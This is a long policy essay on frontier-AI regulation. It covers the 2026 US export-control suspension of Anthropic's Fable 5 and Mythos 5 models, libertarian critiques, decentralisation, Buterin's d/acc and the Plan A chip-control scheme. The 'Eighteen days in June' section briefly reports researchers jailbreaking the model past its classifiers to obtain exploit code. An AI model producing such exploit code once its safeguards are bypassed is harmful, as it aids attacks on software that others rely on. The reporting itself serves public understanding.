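Anthropic hasn't had much success so far either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published another appeal for binding rules on 30 November. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside the company as chilly.

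Yandle's theory can explain why a law passes and why it contains particular exemptions. Its users sometimes forget that such an explanation does not show that the law is bad, since the Baptists may be right about the danger.

### Eighteen days in June

Critics who fear official discretion cite the withdrawal of Anthropic's models as their main example. It began ten days after the White House had said it had no intention of licensing AI. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, notes that the administration had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May.

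The White House order gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to its most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

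On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected.

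On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify weaknesses in software, and in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a weakness. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan cites a report that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

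The two sides describe the morning of 12 June differently. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, citing an unspecified national security threat. In calls that day, Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told him he was making a bad decision.

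The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Nolan reports that the United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

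Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. Talks on Monday 15 June ended with the controls still in place, according to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos again. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

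The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passes the blocked requests to an older model. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right in his letter lifting the controls to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

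### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the controls on 13 June. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reports him saying that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Another official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

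Anthropic's statements support part of this defence. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards kept those abilities from Fable's users, and Anthropic admits that someone will probably defeat such safeguards broadly. An official who learned on Thursday night that researchers had got past Fable's safeguards could not know how much further a hostile government might get. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the argument for speed in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, which describes a sweeping suspension as the cautious course because officials could stop the export first and settle the technical dispute later.

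But the government's reasons varied with the speaker. The Commerce Department's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a regulation on foreign military intelligence without explaining how the models would serve such intelligence work. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem had damaged the government's trust. Fortune (2026) reports that when Fable returned, Lutnick said the government had been making sure of its "alignment" with American interests.

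The technical evidence is also weaker than Sacks suggested. Anthropic says every other model it tried on the same tasks could reproduce the attack code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from a Chinese company. If so, keeping Fable from foreigners would not have kept this ability from China. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom it shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to what the report described. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending their own systems would ask.

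### What the critics say went wrong

Kevin Frazier (2026) of the Cato Institute argued in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* that the order violated four ordinary principles of the rule of law. The public learned of it from Anthropic rather than from the government. No developer could have planned for it, because hardly anyone expected officials to use export controls in this way. The officials' legal authority was doubtful, and they did not treat other companies' similarly capable models the same way.

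Lawyers have since examined the legal authority more closely. Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this covers someone who types a question into Fable, because the user sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on a huge number of its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible but unsettled. He notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same objection.

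Cato's Juan Londoño thinks the result was worse than an FDA for AI. He dislikes the FDA's methods, but says in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026) that the agency at least follows an established process, decides on technical grounds and answers to Congress. Nobody outside the government knew what had made Fable too dangerous to sell or what made it safe again. He calls the voluntary tests a licensing system in disguise, because companies now expect punishment if they decline them. An administration official had similarly told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the government before release.

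The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) suspects that the controls were retaliation. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had tried to exclude Anthropic from military supply chains after a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models. EFF argues that Mythos was not dangerous enough to justify treating one company so differently, but accepts that the risk of cyberattacks may justify limited regulation. It wrongly attributes the controls to an executive order.

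The public evidence does not establish retaliation. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, celebrated the order, and officials had no plans to put similar controls on other models. But the government lifted the controls after 18 days and also held back OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said at the time that he could not tell whether this was a legal campaign against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. This uncertainty hardly affects Londoño's argument, because a company that cannot tell whether it is being punished still has good reason to please the government.

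### Would a statute have helped?

Most of these critics accept some government oversight of frontier models. Frazier and Londoño want Congress to write a statute with clear standards, as does Rozenshtein. Anthropic says that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from a group of security researchers, accepts that states have a right to regulate AI companies. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, October 2026) calls limits on the government's power to punish AI companies as urgent as limits on the companies themselves.

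One can test their conclusion by imagining June under two of the bills now in circulation. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge that Fable posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Amazon's report would probably not have been enough, and Anthropic could have shown the judge that other models produced the same code. (Anthropic wrote the draft after its models had been shut off, and a company in that position has every reason to set the bar high.)

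The FRONTIER Act would have changed less, because it would leave the decision with the commerce secretary. In June that was Lutnick, who sent the letter to Anthropic. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the secretary's emergency order could cover even a developer's internal use of a model. Lutnick would first have had to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", but a secretary willing to stretch the export rules might stretch that phrase too.

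The Commerce Department did cite a statute and a regulation for the June order, but Congress and the department had written them for other purposes. Section 3(c) of the executive order did not prevent this, because it limited only what that section authorised, and another section preserved the powers that agencies already had. A statute on frontier AI would have the same weakness if it left those powers in place. Anthropic's draft tries to prevent this by forbidding every other federal agency to suspend a model.

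A libertarian who wants no controls at all can therefore draw a different lesson from June, that officials will use whatever power they have and that a new statute would give them one more. The episode supports the first claim better than the second, because it shows officials using a broad power that no one had designed for AI and is little evidence of how they would use a narrow one that required a judge's approval. Removing a power may not help much either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours more regulation than Ball does, argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that a government which loses one tool will use another, perhaps a cruder one.

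Congress is also less able than it once was to shield such decisions from the president. At the end of June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president may dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. If Congress created a commission to license frontier models, the president could replace its members whenever he disliked a decision. Mowshowitz thinks this makes impartial regulation of AI much harder. Ball, who agrees with the ruling, would let politicians decide how safe a model must be and leave the testing to private auditors under government supervision. But if the companies chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient, which would bring back the problem of capture.

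## How critics set decentralisation against control

Critics of AI controls often present a choice between decentralisation and central control. This framing favours decentralisation, since few people want to be centrally controlled. But "decentralised" can mean at least three different things, and a policy can promote one of them while undermining another.

### Builders, owners and rule-makers

AI is decentralised in one sense if many people can build models, and in another if many people own the machines that run models or hold copies of the weights. Decentralisation can also mean that many bodies make the rules, such as fifty state legislatures instead of one Congress.

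One of these conditions often holds without the others. A start-up can build a model on rented servers without owning any machines. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has a copy but has built nothing, and if millions of people download the same model, a single company has shaped the answers they all get. State legislatures in the United States decentralise rule-making by writing their own AI laws, but some libertarians, including Londoño, would prefer a single federal law.

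The table gives the likely effects of four federal policies.

| Policy | Who can build models | Who owns machines and weights | Who makes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | Fewer people, since small developers lose published models to adapt | Fewer people hold weights; ownership of machines stays the same | One national authority |
| Antitrust action against a dominant developer | More companies, if rivals gain room to grow | More companies, if a court divides the developer's assets | Federal enforcers and judges gain power over the industry |
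| Chip registration | About the same number | About the same number | One agency gains a list of owners |
| No policy at all | Many small developers, but perhaps few at the frontier | Few owners of large data centres; many holders of open weights while companies publish them | Each company, for its own customers |

Antitrust action shows the conflict most clearly, because breaking up a company takes a strong central authority. The effect of a pause on concentration would also depend on which laboratories it covered. Pausing every leading laboratory would let smaller rivals catch up, but pausing only half of them would help the other half pull ahead.

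### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want people to develop technology as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the movement to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published that July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to ground the movement in physics. They argue that life began when matter arranged itself to draw energy from its surroundings. Jezos sees competition and capitalism as driving progress in the same way.

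In an online discussion in March 2023, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he attacked a movement rather than a particular bill. He said the founders of e/acc had bonded over mocking AI-safety campaigners and effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much of the research on AI risk. The founders planned to contribute to the "techno-capital machine", he said, while their opponents would destroy it and "give the keys to a few hall monitors instead".

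The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, brought these ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen (2023) reduces Hayek's argument about planning to a slogan: "Decentralization harnesses complexity for the benefit of everyone; centralization will starve you to death." He names no bill there either. He argues that AI could save lives, so he opposes any deliberate slowing of it and calls the deaths a delay would cause "a form of murder". A few months earlier, he had applied the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers to AI regulation, as Fortune (2023) reported.

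The manifesto also claims that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels," and much of the contrast depends on this claim. If Andreessen is right, a government that leaves AI alone will get many builders and many owners, so the same policy would produce decentralisation in all its senses.

Opponents reply that AI has economies of scale, so power can concentrate even without a regulator. Developers have generally made models more capable by using more compute, and they pay most of the cost before a model has any customers. Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to train. A company with 100 million subscribers can recover that by charging each one $10, while a rival with one million subscribers would have to charge $1,000. The larger company can undercut the smaller one and still have more to spend on its next model.

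Other forces work against concentration. Running a model costs far less than training it, so once a model has a skill, sharing it is cheap. Training costs can also fall quickly. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points to the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, which cost about $6 million to train, excluding earlier research and experiments. Still, three or four companies could keep this year's best models to themselves even if thousands could match last year's. Andreessen's general case for markets does not establish his prediction about this particular industry.

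### "Orwellian" licences and captured regulators

Adam Thierer sets decentralisation against control when criticising specific proposals such as licensing. In 2023, when Congress was considering how to regulate AI, TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported his view that it would take "Orwellian" surveillance to stop people training frontier models without permission. He also doubted that China would follow the same rules.

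"Orwellian" recalls George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the state watches people through screens in their homes. Applied to licensing, it implies that officials could not enforce the rule without looking into a great many private computers. That claim would be true if anyone could train a frontier model on a laptop, but much weaker if only a few dozen data centres in the world were large enough, so readers need the technical facts to judge whether the word is fair.

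Buterin, who also distrusts central control, describes such control as a spectrum. He places a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the extreme, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He considers secrecy in biotechnology, where companies resist public scrutiny of foods and vaccines, a much milder example. A licence for the largest training runs would fall somewhere between the two, depending on what inspectors could demand to see.

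Thierer uses the contrast again in his June 2026 article for the R Street Institute against state ownership, where he rejects the premise that AI is too important for "competitive markets and decentralized experimentation". He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns a company outright, from a "soft" kind, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. The contrast between decentralisation and control suits state ownership better than licensing, because a government that owned half of each large AI company would also write the rules for their competitors and would lose money if those competitors did well.

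David Sacks of the White House made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture. On 14 October 2025, he replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, saying the company was pursuing capture through "fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him blaming the company for "the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance.

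Sacks opposed state AI laws on behalf of start-ups, so he was defending many people's freedom to build. But the "state regulatory frenzy" was also decentralised rule-making, and a federal law that overrode the states would help start-ups by giving Washington more power. Eight months later Sacks defended the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's two models, which rested on the judgement of a few federal officials. One can consistently want fewer state laws and strong federal powers over national security, but "decentralisation" does not describe that position well.

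### Friends of the free market with government contracts

Some opponents question whether advocates of decentralisation are sincere. The publication Hard Reset did so when introducing an interview with Sarah West, who helps lead AI Now, a research institute critical of the power of large technology companies. The interviewer wrote that technology leaders call regulation the death of innovation, yet the AI industry could not grow as it has without government backing, such as exclusive federal contracts and land deals for data centres. The interviewer named OpenAI, Oracle and Meta as companies seeking long partnerships with the Trump administration, and feared that smaller AI companies would lose out.

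The interviewer also cited a Wired report that the administration had removed blog posts from when Lina Khan led the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. Many of the posts supported open-source AI and consumer protection. The interviewer thought the deletions showed that the administration was not serious about spreading power in the industry.

The contracts are better evidence for this than the deleted blog posts. Public land or an exclusive contract gives a company an advantage that its competitors cannot gain by attracting customers, whereas deleting a blog post does not change any rules. The administration has also promoted American open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to concentrate control of AI.

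The charge is only a partial answer to libertarians. It works against an executive who opposes regulation while lobbying for federal land, since those positions are hard to reconcile, but not against Thierer, who attacks "state corporatism" himself and opposes government shareholdings even when AI companies propose them. Nor does it refute the case against licensing, because an argument can be sound even if the company repeating it wants a subsidy.

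### Controls meant to spread power

Some people who share the critics' outlook, such as Brian Chau, would accept certain limits on hardware. In *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, his response to the paper by Sastry and colleagues, Chau argues that a government could restrict hardware by dealing with a few large suppliers, whereas restricting algorithms would require arresting people for publishing research or code. He thinks a neutral cap on compute would in theory be the best compromise between accelerationists and people who fear a catastrophe.

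Chau rejects much else in the paper. It discusses a "compute reserve", for which the government would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market prices, and he sees no real difference between that and nationalisation. He calls the paper's ideas for directing computing power to favoured uses central planning. He also distrusts a chip registry because he expects a state that insists on knowing everything about an industry to insist on controlling it too.

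Chau distinguishes policies by how much they let an official decide. A compute cap and a compute reserve would each put one authority in charge, but under the cap it would compare a number with a limit, while under the reserve it would decide who gets chips. Counting rule-makers misses this difference, which would matter to a company that had fallen out with the government. Chau prefers the cap, but to enforce it officials would have to know where the large clusters are, and they would probably need something like the registry he rejects. He also doubts that a neutral cap would survive the politics.

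Buterin goes further than Chau. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he sympathised with e/acc but worried that rulers, long limited by a shortage of people to watch everyone else, could use AI instead. OpenAI was then serving more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he feared that a political elite of 500 could use similar tools to control a country. He also criticised safety plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that it will behave well.

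His alternative is "d/acc", where the d stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential (speeding up some technologies more than others). He favours technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as air filters, fast vaccines and secure software. His historical example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade, which helped its cantons keep much of their power. *AISN #27*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, called this view more nuanced than Andreessen's.

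The 2023 essay proposed no specific way to slow dangerous AI. Safety researchers objected that there might be only a few years left to build the defences. Buterin replied in *d/acc* (January 2025) that he would start with legal liability for harm, placed on users where possible. If that was not enough, he would support the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

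Under Buterin's scheme, a security component in each industrial AI chip would let it run only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signatories could not switch off one company's chips or exempt an army's. Consumer devices such as laptops would not need signatures. Buterin prefers this to export controls, which he says rest on trusting one's own side and not the other. He would rather limit everyone "on an equal footing".

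The proposal shows that someone can support chip controls and still want to spread power. In ordinary times it would leave people as free to build models and own chips as before. The signatures, at least, could not be used to impose a selective order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. But all three bodies would have to sign, so any one of them could stop every large AI data centre in the world by refusing. Buterin's design guards against favouritism much better than against a single body that makes a mistake or demands a concession. He admits it has holes and could only buy time, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

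### Whose mistakes spread

The contrast between decentralisation and control is most useful for comparing the effects of mistakes. Customers of an overly cautious company can go to another, but an overly cautious government office keeps the product from everyone in the country, as happened with Fable in June. Andreessen's slogan captures this advantage of having many independent decision-makers.

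The argument for decentralisation leaves out mistakes that harm people who had no part in the decision. Suppose that *n* people hold a dangerous model, and that each independently has a probability *p* of using it to cause a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 0.1 per cent with one holder and about 63 per cent with a thousand. This does not prove that one holder is safer, because a sole holder could use the model to dominate everyone else, and people who want that kind of power may be the most likely to seek the position.

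Buterin proposes reducing the harm each misuse can do. If clean indoor air and quick vaccines could stop an engineered epidemic, a society could tolerate a thousand people with the means to start one. Until such defences exist, his reasoning supports some temporary limits, which he, unlike Andreessen, accepts.

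## The case that chip controls are a modest burden

The weekly signatures Buterin proposes would apply to industrial AI chips but not to laptops. Most serious proposals for controlling AI hardware make the same distinction, and their defenders think it answers much of the libertarian case. They say a government that regulates large buildings full of specialised machines has no need to interfere with what people write, publish or run at home.

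### Why chips

Sastry and colleagues find that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they can be detected, withheld and counted, and few firms make them. Developers also cannot do without compute. According to the United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), developers will rely on it more as their systems become more capable.

Large clusters are detectable because of their size and the electricity they use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained about $7 billion of hardware and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If the trend at that time continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors.

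Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to hand one over and nobody can download one, but excluding buyers is harder in practice. The export-control bureau has so few resources that stopping smuggling has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) adds that buyers in China can redirect chips after import and hide behind shell companies.

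Because compute can be measured, a rule can set a threshold that only a small number of very rich companies would reach. The threshold in the rescinded Diffusion Rule was 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, a single chip would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds to reach the threshold. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips, which would cost $1.3 billion at $40,000 each.

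Production is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying his company's output, rather than electricity, is the bottleneck. Inspectors at a few factories could count most of the world's new AI chips as they were shipped.

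Because of these properties, defenders expect chip controls to spare ordinary speech and software. Officials could limit very large training runs by counting chips and visiting the data centres that bought them, while programmers continued to publish whatever code they liked. Sastry and colleagues recommend rules that exclude small-scale computing and non-AI chips, apply compute controls only to risks that justify acting in advance, and require periodic review of which technologies are covered.

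They also admit that counting operations has limits. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Some narrow models could be dangerous even if they need little compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) partly answers these concerns by arguing that strict governance of even one part of the chain from chips to finished models can be useful.

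### What Plan A would require

Plan A is the most detailed scheme for using these properties. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. *AI 2040*, which announced the plan, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say he wants to use the time to make AI safe and to keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

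Neither government would have to trust the other, because each could check what the other's developers were doing. For that, both would need to know where nearly all the chips were. Scott Alexander describes the resulting duties in his defence of the plan and in a companion essay, *Introducing Plan A*:

- Chip factories would register with the government, admit inspectors and sell only to licensed customers.
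- Buyers such as Google would also register and admit inspectors, and would need permission to resell.
- Data centres would register and pass inspections of their defences against hackers. Owners would move existing chips into licensed sites, where the other country's auditors could examine them. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either Washington or Beijing halt them, with cruder switches until that was ready.
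- Model developers would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and would have to prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. They would also have to stay below a ceiling on AI capabilities, which the two governments would raise together.

Companies would still own their data centres, but they would have to publish nearly all their research, including their algorithms. The plan also provides for monitoring some uses of AI and would end the training of new open-weight models. Both provisions have drawn their own objections.

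The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips through sales records and the size of data centres. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the untraced 1.5 per cent would be 300,000, about nine times as many as the 10²⁶ run above needs. The project calculates that a secret programme with the untraced chips would still take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason it wants the deal to achieve its purpose within that time.

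Plan A would give two governments a kill switch for chips, which goes much further than the bills now in Congress. The Chip Security Act is about where exported chips are, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that checking a chip's location creates no kill switch.

### Alexander's defence

Alexander wrote *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* in reply to people who called Plan A "Orwellian" or a "global panopticon". He also wrote some of the plan's text, though he is not listed as a co-author.

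He first distinguishes the direct harms of regulation from the indirect ones. A ban on cocaine directly affects people who enjoy cocaine. Indirectly, it led to no-knock police raids and street searches, and it enriched the drug cartels that evaded it. He reasons that people who warn of a surveillance state must have indirect effects in mind, so they should explain why paperwork for chip factories would produce them when paperwork in other industries does not.

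He guesses that the controls would directly raise chip prices by a few per cent. He estimates that the price of a given amount of computing normally falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, technical progress would cancel a 5 per cent increase in about seven weeks.

For the indirect effects, Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares AI chips with controlled medicines such as Xanax, an anxiety drug, and Adderall, a stimulant. American law already requires their manufacturers and pharmacies to register and submit to inspection, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can check. Alexander finds these rules infuriating because they lead to forms, quarrels with pharmacists and missed prescriptions. But a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and people who neither make nor take such drugs hardly notice the system.

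He adds that chips should be easier to regulate than Xanax because fewer factories make them and larger companies own those factories. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation. He makes clear in a footnote that this is a guess. His first estimate was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th.

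The distinction between direct and indirect effects shows what would make enforcement harsh. Drug laws need intrusive policing because millions of people want drugs, which are small enough to carry in a pocket. A frontier data centre has one owner and a street address, and it uses an enormous amount of electricity. As long as the rules apply only to such places, Alexander is right that officials can enforce them with auditors.

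His account of the direct costs is much less complete. He counts the cost of the paperwork, but the paperwork exists to enforce a ceiling on what AI can do, which delays whatever better models would have achieved. A limit on supply can hurt users in a way that a registration fee does not. Medicines are an example, which he mentions only in passing when he complains of "crippling shortages". The Drug Enforcement Administration limits how much of Adderall's active ingredient companies may make each year, and patients struggled to fill prescriptions after a shortage began in 2022, though the agency blamed manufacturers for not using their full quotas.

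In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects unregulated AI to bring either catastrophe or rule by a few, and expects the slower path still to bring cures for cancer by 2035. He says that if AI turns out to produce only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other", though someone waiting for one of those inventions could disagree. The controls are a modest burden if his forecast is roughly right, but a considerable waste if AI develops like an ordinary technology.

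Alexander also argues that the United States already has much of this regulation and that nobody complained. In January 2026, he says, the Trump administration made chip makers verify their customers, certify the physical security of the sites where the chips would go, and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. The Institute for Security and Technology confirms the laboratory rule for H200 chips sold to China, but explains it as a way to collect a 25 per cent tariff. Alexander describes the January rules as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, so they are a stronger precedent for putting conditions on sales to a rival country than for inspecting every large buyer at home.

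Comparing Plan A with doing nothing may also make the status quo look better than it is. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the AI Futures Project considers an alternative in which the United States tries to stay ahead of China instead of making a deal. Leaders could then claim that they had to keep the best models to themselves for strategic reasons, which would concentrate power more than shared inspections would. A libertarian who expects the United States to race if it does not negotiate has to compare Plan A with that alternative.

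### Would the controls stay small?

Critics reply that Alexander describes the rules as they first take effect, while prohibitions tend to grow. Federal control of narcotics, his own example, supports them. It began with the Harrison Act of 1914, which on its face required people who produced or dispensed opiates and cocaine to register and pay a small tax. In 1919 the Supreme Court held that a doctor's order for morphine merely to keep an addict comfortable was not a prescription under the law. Federal agents went on to prosecute doctors for such orders, and the registration law became a prohibition that Congress had not voted for.

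Chip controls have already grown in a similar way. The first broad American restrictions on selling AI chips to China came in October 2022. CNAS (2024) notes that a year later the government required licences for dozens more countries and extended the controls to some consumer graphics cards. These included Nvidia's RTX 4090, which gamers could buy for about $1,600. Alexander says that a device costing less than $40,000 will not contain the kind of chip Plan A regulates, but export officials had not been able to keep their rules that far from the consumer market. Nvidia soon offered China a slightly slower card that complied with the rule. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* explains that precise technical definitions are hard to write because designers can work around them. It advises keeping the existing distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now,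 since nobody has proposed a good enough replacement.

Plan A also says when its rules would extend to consumer devices. It estimates that someone would need to link 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which no one could do in secret today. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, however, the plan would consider tradable limits on production, or requiring manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s on current trends. He counts the resulting tax on consumer hardware as a real cost of the plan, but says nobody would need a licence for a laptop.

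Controls can also shrink, as the repeal of the Diffusion Rule showed, so the evidence does not support the claim that prohibitions always grow. It supports the narrower claim that officials will want to lower a threshold whenever technology lets people do the same dangerous thing below it, which is likely to happen repeatedly with AI.

Alexander also answers people who find Plan A premature by saying that nobody expects governments to adopt it before the danger is obvious, and that until then its supporters want only cheap, reversible preparations. To a libertarian, a time of obvious danger is the most worrying time to adopt it. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments gain powers in a crisis and give back only some of them afterwards. In 1933, during a banking crisis, President Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand in most of their gold,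 and they could not freely own bullion again until the end of 1974. When the main export control statute lapsed in 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the regulations in force. Presidents renewed the emergency every year, and continued to do so for years after Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

Plan A's supporters fear the opposite, that their deal will end too soon. Alexander points to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years, and to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026. Both fears could come true together, because either government could end the treaty while the American government kept its domestic registry. It would still have its list of chip owners, its inspectors and perhaps its switches, but not the foreign auditors who had been watching it use them.

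*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that Plan A describes in detail how each country could cripple the other's computing but gives no procedure for settling what developers may do. In the story's example, the two presidents argue by telephone over a Chinese company's new training method until they agree to ban it. One of the plan's creators replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that even improvised bargaining with open research would be better than the present situation. That may be true of relations between the two countries, but a company that has followed every published rule could still lose its data centre for a day because of a quarrel between presidents.

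### Uranium, medicines, presses and codes

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix, and the comparison fits the supply chain well. Enriching uranium, like making advanced chips, takes rare equipment and large plants, and inspectors can measure the output. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. Like a compute threshold, this figure lets the rules ignore small quantities.

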